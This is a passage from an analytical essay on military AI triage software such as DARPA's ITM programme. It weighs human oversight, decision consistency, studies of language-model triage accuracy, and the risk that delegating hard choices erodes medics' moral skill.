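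| March 2022 | DARPA | Algorithms that take over "human-off-the-loop" decisions | The research, and eventual use in small units and field hospitals |
| June 2023 | DARPA | AI to "inform decisions", with both full automation and human override expected | Eventual military systems |
| October 2024 | DARPA | Algorithms "trusted to independently make decisions" | Difficult decisions, especially battlefield triage |
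| August–September 2025 | DARPA | Trust in AI, shown by delegating to it | Research on triage, cyber defence and similar fields |
| January 2026 | Kitware | AI that supports human judgement and does not override it | Triage and cyber defence software |
| August 2026 | Kitware | AI designed to "support rather than replace human judgment" | Healthcare, including battlefields, disasters and rural clinics |

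DARPA's own description hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. The language about supporting human decisions comes mainly from Kitware, which is addressing potential customers outside the programme and invites them to get in touch. Yet Kitware's January article presents DARPA's 85% target as the share of human decisions delegated to AI. That is an odd measure of success for software that leaves the decision to people.

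The two descriptions can both be accurate, because an army can pair a medic with software that is able to work without one. The army's orders and the number of medics it sends would then determine whether the medic or the algorithm decides who is flown out. The developer can promise that a human will stay in charge, but it cannot decide the orders or the number of medics.

### The Dutch pandemic experiment

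Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, compared three ways of sharing triage between a person and software. They ran their experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to ration intensive care.

Twenty-one people with no medical background played the doctor on duty. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and each had to go to intensive care, which had three beds, to a ward with six beds, or home. Participants had a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines for such a crisis. They did the first round alone and then three more in random order:

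- **Advice:** the software showed statistics from other patients and recommended a decision, and the participant decided.
- **Divided work:** the participant gave some patients to the software and triaged the rest.
- **Autonomy:** the software triaged everyone, following values that the participant had stated beforehand.

For divided work and autonomy, the researchers gave the software a model of the participant's own values, which makes the experiment especially relevant to ITM. The software gave each patient one to three points for symptom severity, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Patients with three or more points went to intensive care, those with at least two went to the ward, and the rest were sent home. In the researchers' example, a participant favours patients who are older, female, married or employed in care. A single,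 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness starts with 2 points, loses 0.8 and is sent home with a score of 1.2.

#### What the participants felt and did

The researchers used a questionnaire to measure how much control participants felt they had, and found no significant difference between the rounds. Participants' contentment with the decisions afterwards did not differ significantly either. According to the paper's abstract, people could exercise more control with advice or divided work, but the participants' ratings do not show this.

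The arrangement did affect how well the decisions followed the guidelines. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience had judged beforehand which decisions would comply for each patient. Overall, 54% of the participants' decisions complied. Compliance was highest with divided work, followed by advice. With autonomy, it was not significantly better than when participants worked alone. More of the simulated patients also survived with divided work or advice than with autonomy, although the researchers do not claim that their model of patients' health is medically valid.

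Participants also rated their moral load, for instance by saying whether they had made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life. Their ratings were lowest under autonomy. Danaher would count this relief as a benefit of delegation. But participants also liked autonomy least, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. In an earlier study that Van den Bosch and colleagues cite, medical experts distanced themselves from the software's decisions despite being told to stay critical.

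With so few participants, the questionnaire could easily have missed a real difference in how much control they felt. But the same people produced clearly different results under arrangements they rated similarly, so a medic saying they feel in control would not be good evidence that they are.

#### Why divided work did best

Autonomy may have done badly because the scoring was crude. A patient with severe symptoms starts with three points, so any net deduction sends that patient to the ward even if an intensive-care bed is free. Under divided work, the software used the same scoring but left the decision to the participant when patients' scores were within half a point of each other. It also alerted the participant when a shortage of beds forced it to give someone less care than it had calculated.

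The most successful arrangement therefore gave the software the clearer cases and returned the close ones to a person. DARPA planned nearly the opposite for ITM, which focuses on decisions that experts disagree about. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from returning the close cases, but an army could test this by comparing software that returns them with software that does not.

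There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. The participants were not medics, and they reported little time pressure, whereas the medic on the patrol has little time. The nurse assessed each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left, so a participant who sensibly kept the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker could lose marks. Everyone also worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the later improvement. It would not explain the differences between the three arrangements, because their order was random.

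The researchers also tested whether decisions reflected each participant's values, but they found no detectable connection between stated values and decisions, even when people worked alone. They blame their questionnaire, which simply asked whether, for example, married patients should have priority. ITM avoids this problem to some extent by inferring values from choices. The result is still a warning for any army that plans to keep control by asking officers for their values in advance and letting the software apply them.

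### Should the software recommend anything?

A tablet could show the medic only the two soldiers' vital signs, or it could also recommend treating the rifleman first. Showing only the information seems to leave more room for judgement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems. In 12 simulated cases of injured children, the clinicians had limited time to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI support in some cases, a display that organised the patient's information in others, and the same display followed by a recommendation in the rest. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made some of them wrong.

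Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with information and a recommendation than with no support. Information alone brought no significant improvement over no support, but its results also did not differ significantly from those of information with a recommendation. Neither kind of support made decisions slower. The experiment shows that information and a recommendation together can help trained people in a hurry, but not how much the recommendation contributed.

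The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, after many clinicians had formed a view, so they could use it as a check. Some valued the second opinion, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

Whether people see an AI's advice before or after forming their own view matters more when they are rushed. Mastrianni and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who saw an AI's prediction first were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In another, people who answered first were more willing to accept the AI's advice when they had more time. Both results suggest that hurried people stick with whatever came first. A hurried medic who sees the AI's ranking of the soldiers first will tend to keep it, while one who has already examined them will tend to keep their own view, even against good advice. A third experiment found that under time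 pressure, showing the advice first produced faster answers that were about as accurate. An army that wants speed therefore has a reason to show medics the ranking first, even though this makes their judgement less independent.

The trauma study supports recommendations only for the medical part of triage, because doctors can be right or wrong about whether a child needs a transfusion.

### Time, information and the authority to refuse

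A person who approves the software's output without judging it is what Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, call a "human rubber stamp". Zhou is a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl is a researcher at the Geneva Academy, which specialises in humanitarian law. They argue that the law of armed conflict places its duties ultimately on human beings, so software may inform a judgement that the law requires but may not replace it. For decisions to use force, they propose several conditions:

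- users can compare the output with data from another source;
- users have enough time to question it;
- the armed forces limit the software to clearly defined tasks or settings;
- lawyers review it, taking account of how people behave when they use it under pressure.

They also urge particular caution with software that recommends actions or predicts what people will do, and suggest restricting systems that keep learning while in use.

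Zhou and Greipl were not writing about triage, but most of their conditions apply to it because Article 12 also calls for a human judgement, about medical urgency. The medic on the patrol can meet the first condition by taking each soldier's pulse, and two minutes may be enough for that if nobody else needs help. Zhou and Greipl also think AI works well on goals that people can turn into mathematics, such as where to position forces, but not on the contextual judgements that the law demands. This limit on tasks is harder for ITM to satisfy because it turns a judgement about whom to save into the distance between two numbers.

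The medic also needs to be free to reject the tool's ranking. Gerke asked in Proto whether medics must follow a tool they disagree with, and Kitware's advice settles that question on paper. But an army can discourage refusals without forbidding them. If medics have to write a report when they reject a ranking but not when they accept one, a tired medic has a reason to accept. It would be fairer to ask for a reason in both cases, or in neither until something goes wrong.

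Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, doubts that the human's place in the process should matter so much. Including a person can create a false sense of security and may add to the burden on someone already under stress. Kahn's example is the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter launched by catapult from aircraft carriers. Pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. The pilot remains responsible without directly controlling the aircraft. Kahn would rather rely on testing, training and military rules about who is accountable for what.

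This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a medic's approval as proof of safety. It also shows that taking a person out of the loop can be the responsible choice. But everyone agrees on what a good catapult launch is, and engineers can count the failures. Testing could likewise show that software recognises internal bleeding better than medics do, but not that the rifleman deserves the seat when both soldiers are equally urgent. The comparison with the F/A-18 therefore does not apply to the decisions for which DARPA created ITM.

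### Which objections the reply answers

Keeping a human in charge best answers the objection about responsibility. A medic who has examined both soldiers, knows why the software ranked them as it did, and can refuse without penalty has the control and knowledge that blame requires. If that medic sends the wrong soldier, there is no responsibility gap. The officers and developers remain responsible for what they put into the ranking. But if the medic lacks the time or information to judge the ranking, their approval mainly puts them in the moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for a decision they had little control over.

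Keeping a human in charge cannot answer the objection about automation bias, because that bias arises only when a person is involved in the decision. Defenders have not yet shown how often medics would catch a wrong ranking.

The legal problem with affiliation also remains when a medic has the final say, because a ranking that mixes urgency with loyalty to the unit can lead a conscientious medic to break Article 12 without realising it. Showing medical urgency separately would help, since the medic could then ignore the rest. Giving the medic the final say does even less to address ethics-washing, which concerns how developers and governments present a system long before a medic uses it. How having the final say affects medics' moral skill depends on how often they decide before looking at the screen.

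### When there is nobody to decide

The reply assumes that a trained person is available, but DARPA is interested in cases where no trained person is. In its 2025 answers to bidders, DARPA said that novices often face highly complex decisions because no leader or technical expert is available on the battlefield. The same research call, as listed on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, describes medics who are overwhelmed and have no basis for deciding whether to delegate. Kitware likewise expects decision support to help most where staff are few and exhausted, patients' histories are missing and connections are unreliable. In these conditions, a medic is also least able to question a recommendation, and a doctor elsewhere may be unable to approve one.

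A soldier with little medical training must then decide alone, decide with advice, or let the software decide, so critics cannot compare the software with a rested expert. The Dutch experiment offers some guidance because its participants were also novices. Giving them advice produced significantly better compliance than leaving them to decide alone, but letting the software decide did not. If that held in combat, even an untrained soldier would do better deciding with advice than letting the software decide. A lost connection would not change this, provided the software ran on the tablet itself.

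A shortage of medics is a different problem, because one medic with thirty casualties cannot examine them all in time, even with final authority over every decision. Something like the Dutch divided-work arrangement may be the best available, with the software sorting the clear cases and sending the close ones to the medic. But the army would then have delegated the decisions about patients the medic never sees. It would have to defend that choice by showing how accurately the software sorts those patients, because it could not honestly claim that the medic had supervised the sorting.

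## Would algorithms make hard decisions more consistent, and would that be an improvement?

Defenders of triage software also argue that tired and frightened people treat similar casualties differently and that software need not, whether or not a medic stays in charge. Trained people do vary a great deal in triage, and software can be much more consistent. But consistent software can make the same mistake every time, and software that copies each medic's priorities leaves the medics disagreeing as much as before, or more.

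### How much people vary

Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, use "noise" to mean unwanted random variation in judgement. They reviewed 14 studies of doctors' decisions. In one, surgeons judged the same 19 test cases on two occasions. In 12 of the 19, at least a fifth of the answers changed. The surgeons also disagreed with each other, with more than 90% agreeing in only five cases. In eight of nine control cases, more than 95% of them agreed, so they were not simply careless.

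Triage shows similar variation. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* tested a version of the South African Triage Scale, which sorts patients into four levels of urgency. For nine of the 30 written cases, raters' choices spanned all four levels. In a simulated major incident described in *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, ambulance, police and fire crews sorted about 80% of casualties correctly, but individual runs ranged from 70% to 89%.

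Some evidence suggests that people make worse decisions in bad conditions. In one trial reviewed by Dlugos and colleagues, 63% of trainee surgeons made at least one unsafe decision when researchers distracted them during an operation. None of this evidence comes from combat, where conditions are presumably harder.

People make the same argument about weapons. One applicant to ASIMOV told The New Republic that, in theory, an AI could be far better than people at strictly following the law of armed conflict. In *War and Technology*, French describes a similar claim by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks fear and rage too often lead soldiers to break that law. French replies that Arkin is comparing real soldiers with robots that exist only in theory. French also says that violations are the exception in well-disciplined units, and that better training could make them rarer.

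French also tells of Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel in Somalia who had orders to destroy three enemy tanks near a poor neighbourhood. The turrets swung towards the Americans, and Campbell's crews begged to fire. Campbell refused, and children climbed out of the tanks, which the enemy crews had abandoned overnight. Software that treated every such tank alike might well have fired. The story shows that departing from the usual response can be good judgement, though one case cannot show how often hesitation saves lives and how often it leads to deaths.

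Human error in combat does not always come from exhaustion. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and authorising fire on the wrong location twenty hours into a firefight. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos writes that radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same conclusion. An algorithm that relied on the same reports could have made the same choice every time. Ramos thinks a system that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he would not let it make the decision.

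### Agreeing with yourself, with others and with the facts

"Consistent" can mean that one medic decides the same case the same way on different days, or that different medics decide it the same way. People also use the word loosely to mean that medics decide correctly. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others.

In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, 102 medical students and junior doctors sorted 25 written cases. When they judged a case again, they made exactly the same choice 74% of the time. Agreement between trainees was only fair, with a kappa of 0.28 to 0.29, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 74% includes agreement by chance, but they suggest that the trainees were more consistent with their own earlier choices than with each other's.

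Ambulance staff in *Validity and reliability of the South African Triage Scale in prehospital providers* agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.71. Yet they got 43% of the scores wrong because they miscalculated part of the score or misapplied the scale's clinical signs, often in the same way. A commander who looked only at their agreement would have thought they were doing a good job.

A formal procedure can help people agree to a limited extent. *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions* compared doctors' own priorities for intensive care with the priorities they reached by answering an algorithm's questions. Agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.61. The gain was modest partly because the doctors still had to answer the questions, and they agreed much less on the fourth question than on the first three. Triage software has the same limit if two medics describe the same wound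 differently.

### Copying each medic can widen the differences between them

Kitware's arithmetic gives the same choice whenever the ratings and the target are the same, so it should help with the first kind of consistency. Whether it helps medics agree with each other depends on whose priorities it copies. If every tablet copied the priorities of the same pool of experts, medics' decisions would differ less. If each commander tuned the software personally, who got the seat on the helicopter would depend on whose profile was on the tablet, just as it now depends on which medic is there.

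Individual tuning could even make disagreement worse. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues explain in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* that Kitware assesses alignment by averaging the attribute values of the options the algorithm chose and comparing the average with the target. Suppose researchers score medics the same way, using a series of cases in which the two options always rate 0.9 and 0.1 for affiliation. A medic who scores 0.55 has favoured the home unit in 56% of these cases, and one who scores 0.45 has favoured it in 44%. The two medics have very similar tendencies, but if their choices vary at random, they will disagree about half the time.

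The software always picks the option nearest the target. For the first medic that is the rifleman, because 0.9 is closer to 0.55 than 0.1 is, and for the second it is the allied soldier. Each medic's slight preference therefore becomes a fixed rule, and the two algorithms give different answers every time.

This consistency would not raise the alignment score. The first algorithm's choices average 0.9 against a target of 0.55, which gives a score of 0.65. An algorithm that chose at random but sent the rifleman 56% of the time would score almost 1. The problem would be smaller in practice, because real scenarios offer options with a wider range of values. Still, an army that wanted consistency would have to measure it separately from alignment.

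### A steadier algorithm can still be unfair

The standard way to combine the two sources of error is

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the errors spread around that average. In an invented example, medics rate each casualty's urgency from 0 to 100. Their ratings of allied soldiers are right on average but have a spread of 10 points, so their mean squared error is 0² + 10² = 100. An algorithm underrates allied soldiers by 6 points on average, perhaps because its developers used only their own army's casualty reports. Its spread is 2 points, so its mean squared error is 6² + 2² = 40.

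The algorithm is more accurate by this measure, but it underrates nearly all of the allied soldiers, while the medics underrate about half and overrate the rest. How much this matters depends on how close the decision is. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that everyone knows the rifleman's urgency is 67, and that the allied soldier needs the seat more.

| Allied soldier's true urgency | Medic wrongly sends the rifleman | Algorithm wrongly sends the rifleman |
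|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% of the time | Almost never |
| 70 | 38% of the time | 93% of the time |

The algorithm is far safer for the allied soldier than the medic is when that soldier's need is much greater, but it nearly always leaves the allied soldier behind when the two patients' needs are close.

French argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number, and that it would be unethical to use a triage system that made fewer mistakes than medics but consistently underestimated the survival chances of one race or gender. This is too strong as a general rule. If 90 out of 100 such cases had the wider gap, the algorithm would wrongly leave about 9 allied soldiers behind and the medics about 13, so the allied soldiers would have reason to prefer the biased algorithm to the medics, and even more reason to demand that someone correct it. Adding 6 points to every allied soldier's rating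 would remove the algorithm's bias and cut its mean squared error from 40 to 4, but no such adjustment would remove the medics' noise.

That is the best argument for algorithms here, but it requires the army to know how urgent each casualty's condition really is and to check the errors for each group. The comparison also favors the medics because it assumes they have no bias. *Sort, Assess, Life-Saving Intervention, Triage With Drone Assistance in Mass Casualty Simulation* reports another simulation, in which participants classified only 52% of casualties correctly and 39 of the 44 participants tended to underestimate urgency.

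### How steady are language models?

In an early test, reported in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) asked three models which of two patients should get the only free appointment at a clinic. Each model compared 200 pairs three times. Agreement with an expert clinician was poor, with average kappas between 0.17 and 0.23, and some models' choices changed between runs.

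Kohane then showed the models 100 of the clinician's decisions as examples. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinician rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but Gemini Advanced's fell from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.17 to 0.05. To summarise such effects, Kohane proposed an Alignment Compliance Index, which adds the change in a model's agreement with the clinician to the change in its agreement with itself. A model could therefore score well by becoming more consistent while agreeing less with the clinician. Because the models were compared with only one clinician's preferences, poor agreement did not necessarily mean bad triage.

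Newer models are much more consistent when given the same case repeatedly. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort 50 written telephone triage cases into five bands of urgency ten times, both on its own and in three versions with outside help. In the version with the most help, the model only answers a nursing guideline's questions one by one, and a fixed rule bases the recommendation on the first "yes", starting from the most urgent questions.

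| Version | Agreement with itself (kappa) | Average accuracy | Cases right on all ten runs | Cases wrong on all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.89 | 66% | 28 | 12 |
| Model with web search | 0.84 | 71% | 28 | 9 |
| Model reading the guideline | 0.94 | 92% | 43 | 1 |
| Model answering the guideline's questions | 0.96 | 97% | 47 | 0 |

On its own, the model was consistent but often wrong. Running it ten times and taking a vote would not have corrected the 12 cases it always got wrong. Most of those errors would disappear if the model had a good guideline to follow, but these cases were written to test that guideline. On two outside sets of cases, the fullest version assigned patients to the right level of care only 41% and 58% of the time, partly because many of the descriptions lacked details the guideline needed, as could easily happen in a report shouted over a radio.

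Giving a model identical text ten times is an easy test of consistency. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reworded medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone while trying to keep the medical facts the same. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than physicians on the original cases, at 91.7% against 90.5%, but lost about 10 percentage points when the patient's language became more colourful. The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer had not changed. Physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13. This comparison favours the physicians, because the researchers chose cases where the physicians' answers were stable, and the models were old. But a triage tool should not rank a soldier differently because the person reporting the wound is panicking, and testers could check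 this by rewording the same reports.

Decisions can also become inconsistent when an army changes models. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates the probability a model assigns to an emergency from the weight it gives to missing one versus raising a false alarm. If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as raising a false alarm, the model should send a patient to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 50% when *r* is 1 and about 9% when *r* is 10.

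The strongest models in the study, including Claude Fable 5, were very good at telling which patients were more likely to need emergency care. But when nobody stated a value for *r*, the value implied by their choices differed between models, and it also changed with how much reasoning the same model did. A software update could therefore change how many casualties an army treats as urgent without any officer deciding on it. Stating the priority usually moved a model's choices in the right direction, although the Claude models moved less than the researchers asked.

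### When a whole force makes the same mistake

Separate medics can catch each other's errors. Suppose the medic on the patrol and a second medic at an aid station each have a 10% chance of mistaking a serious wound for a minor one. If their errors are independent, both will make the mistake in 1 case out of 100. If both rely on the same software and the same report, both could make it in as many as 10. In that worst case, the second check would add nothing, even though the soldier would appear to have had a second opinion.

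Buying software from different companies might not prevent shared errors. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models agreed with each other more than with the correct level of urgency, and all of them underrated the most urgent cases. They relied mainly on the patient's initial complaint and made poor use of what came later. The researchers warn that combining several models' votes could make these errors worse.

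In the same study, three expert clinicians read 50 of the conversations and could choose when to commit to an answer. Their agreement with the correct levels was between 0.89 and 0.94 on a version of kappa that counts large misses more heavily. The best model scored 0.295. The clinicians waited for more of the conversation, while most models committed early. Both named models have since had successors, which may do better. An army would still need to test whether different models' errors are independent, as well as how often each model errs.

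Fitting the software to different medics does not guarantee independent errors either, because every copy may run on the same model. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 triage cases to test whether models could match high and low targets on attributes such as fairness and risk aversion. When GPT-4o decided directly from the scenario, its choices matched the high targets 88% of the time and the low ones 22%. The paper's own method, which lists the relevant factors and weighs them before choosing, raised the low figure to 68%, compared with 90.5% for high targets. Software fitted to a medic who scores low on these attributes would therefore often reflect the model's leanings instead of the medic's.

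One advantage of a shared error is that developers can correct it on every tablet at once. They first have to find it, though, and the evidence is often missing in triage. If the allied soldier dies on the ground, nobody can find out whether an earlier flight would have saved him. Dlugos and colleagues make the same point about treatment in general, where doctors usually cannot know what the alternative would have done. An army would learn more from exercises with known injuries, especially if it compared error rates for its own soldiers, allies, enemies and civilians.

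### When medics reasonably disagree

The formula for bias and noise measures errors against a correct answer. How likely a casualty is to bleed to death within the hour has a correct answer, at least in principle, but the choices that DARPA calls difficult do not. Critics can therefore fairly object that reasonable disagreement about those choices is not an error for software to remove.

Some differences are also sensible responses to circumstances. Yamin and colleagues argue that no weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms is right everywhere, because a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably choose differently. Similarly, a medic who expects another helicopter in twenty minutes can take a risk that would be reckless if no other flight were coming. Unless a rule accounted for such circumstances, it would make decisions more consistent by removing these sensible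 differences.

The reply is that a soldier's chances should not depend on which medic arrives. Dlugos and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary patients' care should not depend on whom they see or when. This argument does not require a right answer, because a difference in treatment can be unfair even if neither decision was a mistake. Judges have no exact correct sentence either, but if two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances and one gets a year in prison while the other gets ten, the second has a fair complaint.

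But uniformity can deprive some patients of any chance of being treated first. Suppose half of an army's medics favour the patient with more years to live, and the other half favour the patient with the worse wound. An older soldier with a worse wound than a younger comrade has an even chance of going first, depending on which medic is on duty. If the army makes every medic favour the patient with more years to live, the older soldier always waits. The medics' disagreement had worked like a lottery, although nobody had agreed to one. If the army thinks both soldiers deserve a chance, it would do better to draw lots openly than to rely on who happens to be on duty.

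The case for consistency is therefore strongest for medical judgements and for rules that already bind everyone, such as Article 12's requirement to prioritise by medical urgency. Where only values are at stake, the case for consistency supports a common rule that the army has chosen openly and can defend to its soldiers. It does not support tuning software to each medic.

Armies could also reduce much of the variation without software. *Enhancing Mass Casualty Response in the US Department of Defense* examined seven doctrine documents and found no standard approach to triage protocols, ethical questions or the care of "expectant" casualties, whom medics do not expect to survive. The 18 training courses it reviewed gave medics between 3 and 18 hours of instruction. Some American medics may therefore disagree because the military trained them differently, and a common protocol with more practice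 would be a cheap remedy. Software could then help medics apply the protocol, as Janiszewski and colleagues' system does with its nursing guideline, without imitating anyone's values.

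## Does handing over hard choices weaken the moral skill of personnel?

Medics need practice to sort casualties well, and they get less of it when software ranks casualties for them. Critics fear this could cause moral deskilling, in which medics lose the ability to make hard choices or never acquire it. The argument is plausible, and it applies to ITM more than to most military software because DARPA wants algorithms to take over the hardest choices. The evidence for it is much weaker. The best-known study is about doctors looking for growths in the bowel, and a later trial found no lasting loss of skill.

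### The supervisor who never decided

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, took the word "deskilling" from studies of workers such as machinists, whose craft lost value once factories bought automatic machine tools. The argument about soldiers has five steps:

1. People acquire moral skill by making moral decisions repeatedly, learning from the results, and accepting correction from people who already decide well.
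2. Machines that make those decisions take away the practice.
3. Supervising the machines does not replace it, because approving or vetoing a decision takes a much narrower skill than making one. A supervisor may also have only a fraction of a second for each decision and hundreds of machines to watch.
4. Nobody is fit to overrule a decision without expertise in making decisions of that kind.
5. Armies that automate moral decisions will therefore run short of people fit to supervise the machines.

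The idea that morality takes practice comes from Aristotle. People become honest by telling the truth, at first by copying someone who is already honest. In time they also learn whom to tell, when, and how much. Vallor thinks virtue requires more than this kind of skill, because a person can see what is right and still not do it.

The argument directly challenges the defence that a medic stays in charge. The medic's power to reject the tablet's ranking protects the allied soldier only if the medic could have ranked the two casualties well without the tablet.

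One objection is that soldiers rarely have time for moral reflection. Vallor replies that expertise lets people see the right course quickly, without working through principles. Not every officer has this expertise, but if nobody in the chain of command does, good rules will not prevent a disaster, because nobody will know how to apply them.

Vallor also thinks the loss would matter even if machines decided as well as people or better, just as many people would regret the end of handicraft even if factories made equally good objects. This is hard to accept for triage. A wounded soldier has every reason to prefer the more accurate decision, and an army that withheld a life-saving tool to keep its medics in practice would be using patients for training. The better reason to worry is that medics still need the skill when tablets break or lose their connections, and somebody has to notice when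 the tablets are wrong.

### A medic with two years on the tablet

Suppose a patrol medic has used triage software for two years, approving 200 of its rankings and making only five without help. If the tablet fails, the medic can still stop bleeding and take a pulse, having done both every week, but has hardly practised choosing between two people who both need the only evacuation seat. Approving the 200 rankings may have taught the medic a lot about the software but very little about what they would have chosen without it.

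A recruit who starts with the tablet is in a worse position than an experienced medic who gets rusty. The experienced medic once had the skill, so an instructor could notice the decline, but the recruit has no earlier performance to compare against. The army could therefore lose the skill over one generation of medics without any individual medic getting worse.

The effect on moral skill depends heavily on which decisions the software takes. If it returned the close cases to a person, as in the Dutch pandemic experiment, medics would keep the practice that Vallor thinks important. But ITM's algorithms are meant to take over those cases. They also depend on trusted experts whose choices developers can copy, and those experts presumably learned by making such choices. If the next generation seldom makes them, developers will have fewer experts to copy. They could keep using the old profiles,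 but few people could tell when the profiles no longer fit the wars the army was fighting.

Relying on software may also become a habit. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that officers who routinely defer to a machine shape their characters by doing so, just as officers who decide for themselves do. Both writers teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School and favour using AI. They accept that it may improve decisions but argue that it can erode judgement at the same time. Participants in the Dutch experiment reported a lower moral load when software did all the triage. On this view, that reduction could be a warning sign as well as a relief.

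Vallor allows that decision trees and legalistic templates can also weaken moral skill, even without a computer. The same concern would apply to a common triage protocol for medics. But a medic who follows a protocol still examines the patient and answers each question, and so loses less practice than one who receives a finished ranking from an algorithm.

### Do soldiers learn morality from war?

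Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that handing over hard choices weakens the moral skill of personnel. In the My Lai massacre of March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Hugh Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot, landed between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers to stop the killing. Vallor has used Thompson as a model of military virtue. Hovd points out that Thompson had been a boy scout, was active in a church, and grew up in a family in Georgia that denounced racism. Much of the moral skill he showed that day probably came from his upbringing.

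Hovd thinks Vallor's argument requires military virtue to be a separate kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. This would be strange, because the average soldier sees too little combat to form any habit from it. It would also mean that civilians, including the politicians who oversee the army, could not judge what soldiers do.

This is convincing about courage and decency but less so about triage. Thompson had to recognise a massacre, which most decent people could do, and then find the courage to stop it. A kind and brave recruit may still spend the whole two minutes on whichever soldier is screaming loudest. Vallor's argument can hold without a separate military virtue, as long as decent people still have something important to learn.

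Hovd's point about experience is harder to answer. Few medics face a mass-casualty event more than once or twice, so most of their practice at ranking casualties must come from exercises, and using software in the field would take away little of it. But if real cases are that rare, each one a medic hands over is a large part of the field experience they will ever get.

#### A change in the rules

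Hovd does not dismiss deskilling, but expects to find it in people's surroundings, since a skill depends on those as well as on the person. In 1951 the National Basketball Association widened the lane under the basket from 6 feet to 12, which curbed tall players such as George Mikan. Mikan could still do everything he had done the year before, but it was less effective.

New technology can change the conditions in which people make moral judgements. Drones made air strikes cheaper and less risky for the United States, which could then carry out many more. An official who asked whether each strike was proportionate could miss the effect on people who lived with armed aircraft constantly overhead. Hovd therefore thinks senior leaders are more likely than the average drone operator to lack the skill these judgements require.

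The same could happen in triage. Each medic might have good reason to accept a particular ranking, yet across 500 evacuations allied soldiers might wait longer than the home unit's own, and no single medic would see the pattern. Training medics to make hard choices would not be enough to correct it, because someone at headquarters would have to compare the waiting times, recognize the difference as a moral problem, and have the authority to act on it.

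Hovd is fairly relaxed about moral know-how moving from people into the design of technology, provided the institution as a whole keeps it. An ITM profile preserves some of that know-how by recording how an expert tended to choose, but it does not preserve the expert's ability to recognise when that tendency would be a mistake.

#### Is "deskilling" the right word?

Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, consider the question critically important but think deskilling may be the wrong concept for investigating it. They also object that the debate confuses "the warrior" with "the soldier" and relies on a highly speculative idea of autonomous weapons.

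The first complaint has some merit. Harry Braverman, who made the concept of deskilling famous in 1974, was writing about power. As Hovd explains, Braverman thought machinery and new management methods moved knowledge from workers to managers and engineers, so workers lost control even as the firm came to know more. Losing the ability to judge right from wrong is a different matter, and we can learn little about it from evidence about machinists.

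The other two complaints weaken the case against ITM less. ITM's software exists, and medics have tried it in experiments. The argument about practice applies to anyone who has to make hard choices well, including a medic who never fires a shot, so it doesn't depend on any ideal of the warrior.

Another critic, Nigel Biggar, expects soldiers who work with AI to become "differently skilled". Medics might get worse at ranking casualties and better at spotting readings that cannot be right. Whether that would be a good exchange depends on how reliably the tablets work.

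### The surrender of Ruslan Anitin

Sparrow argued in 2013 that drone pilots far from danger have little need for courage, loyalty, honour or mercy. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, disagree and cite a case from Ukraine. In 2023, Ukrainian drones were chasing a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, along a trench when he raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but did not attack. Their officers conferred and ordered them to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to the Ukrainian lines. One pilot later said he had felt sorry for Anitin, even though he was an enemy.

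The story is good evidence that working through a screen does not prevent mercy. Rebera and Wood add that soldiers out of danger often have more time to think than soldiers under fire, so distance may even improve their judgement.

But the case is a better reply to Sparrow than to Vallor, because Vallor's worry is about who decides, and here people did. The pilots saw a man begging, hesitated, and asked their officers, which is the kind of practice Vallor wants soldiers to have. If the drone had decided whether to strike, the pilots would have had no such practice, and Anitin might have had no one to plead with.

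### Has moral deskilling already happened?

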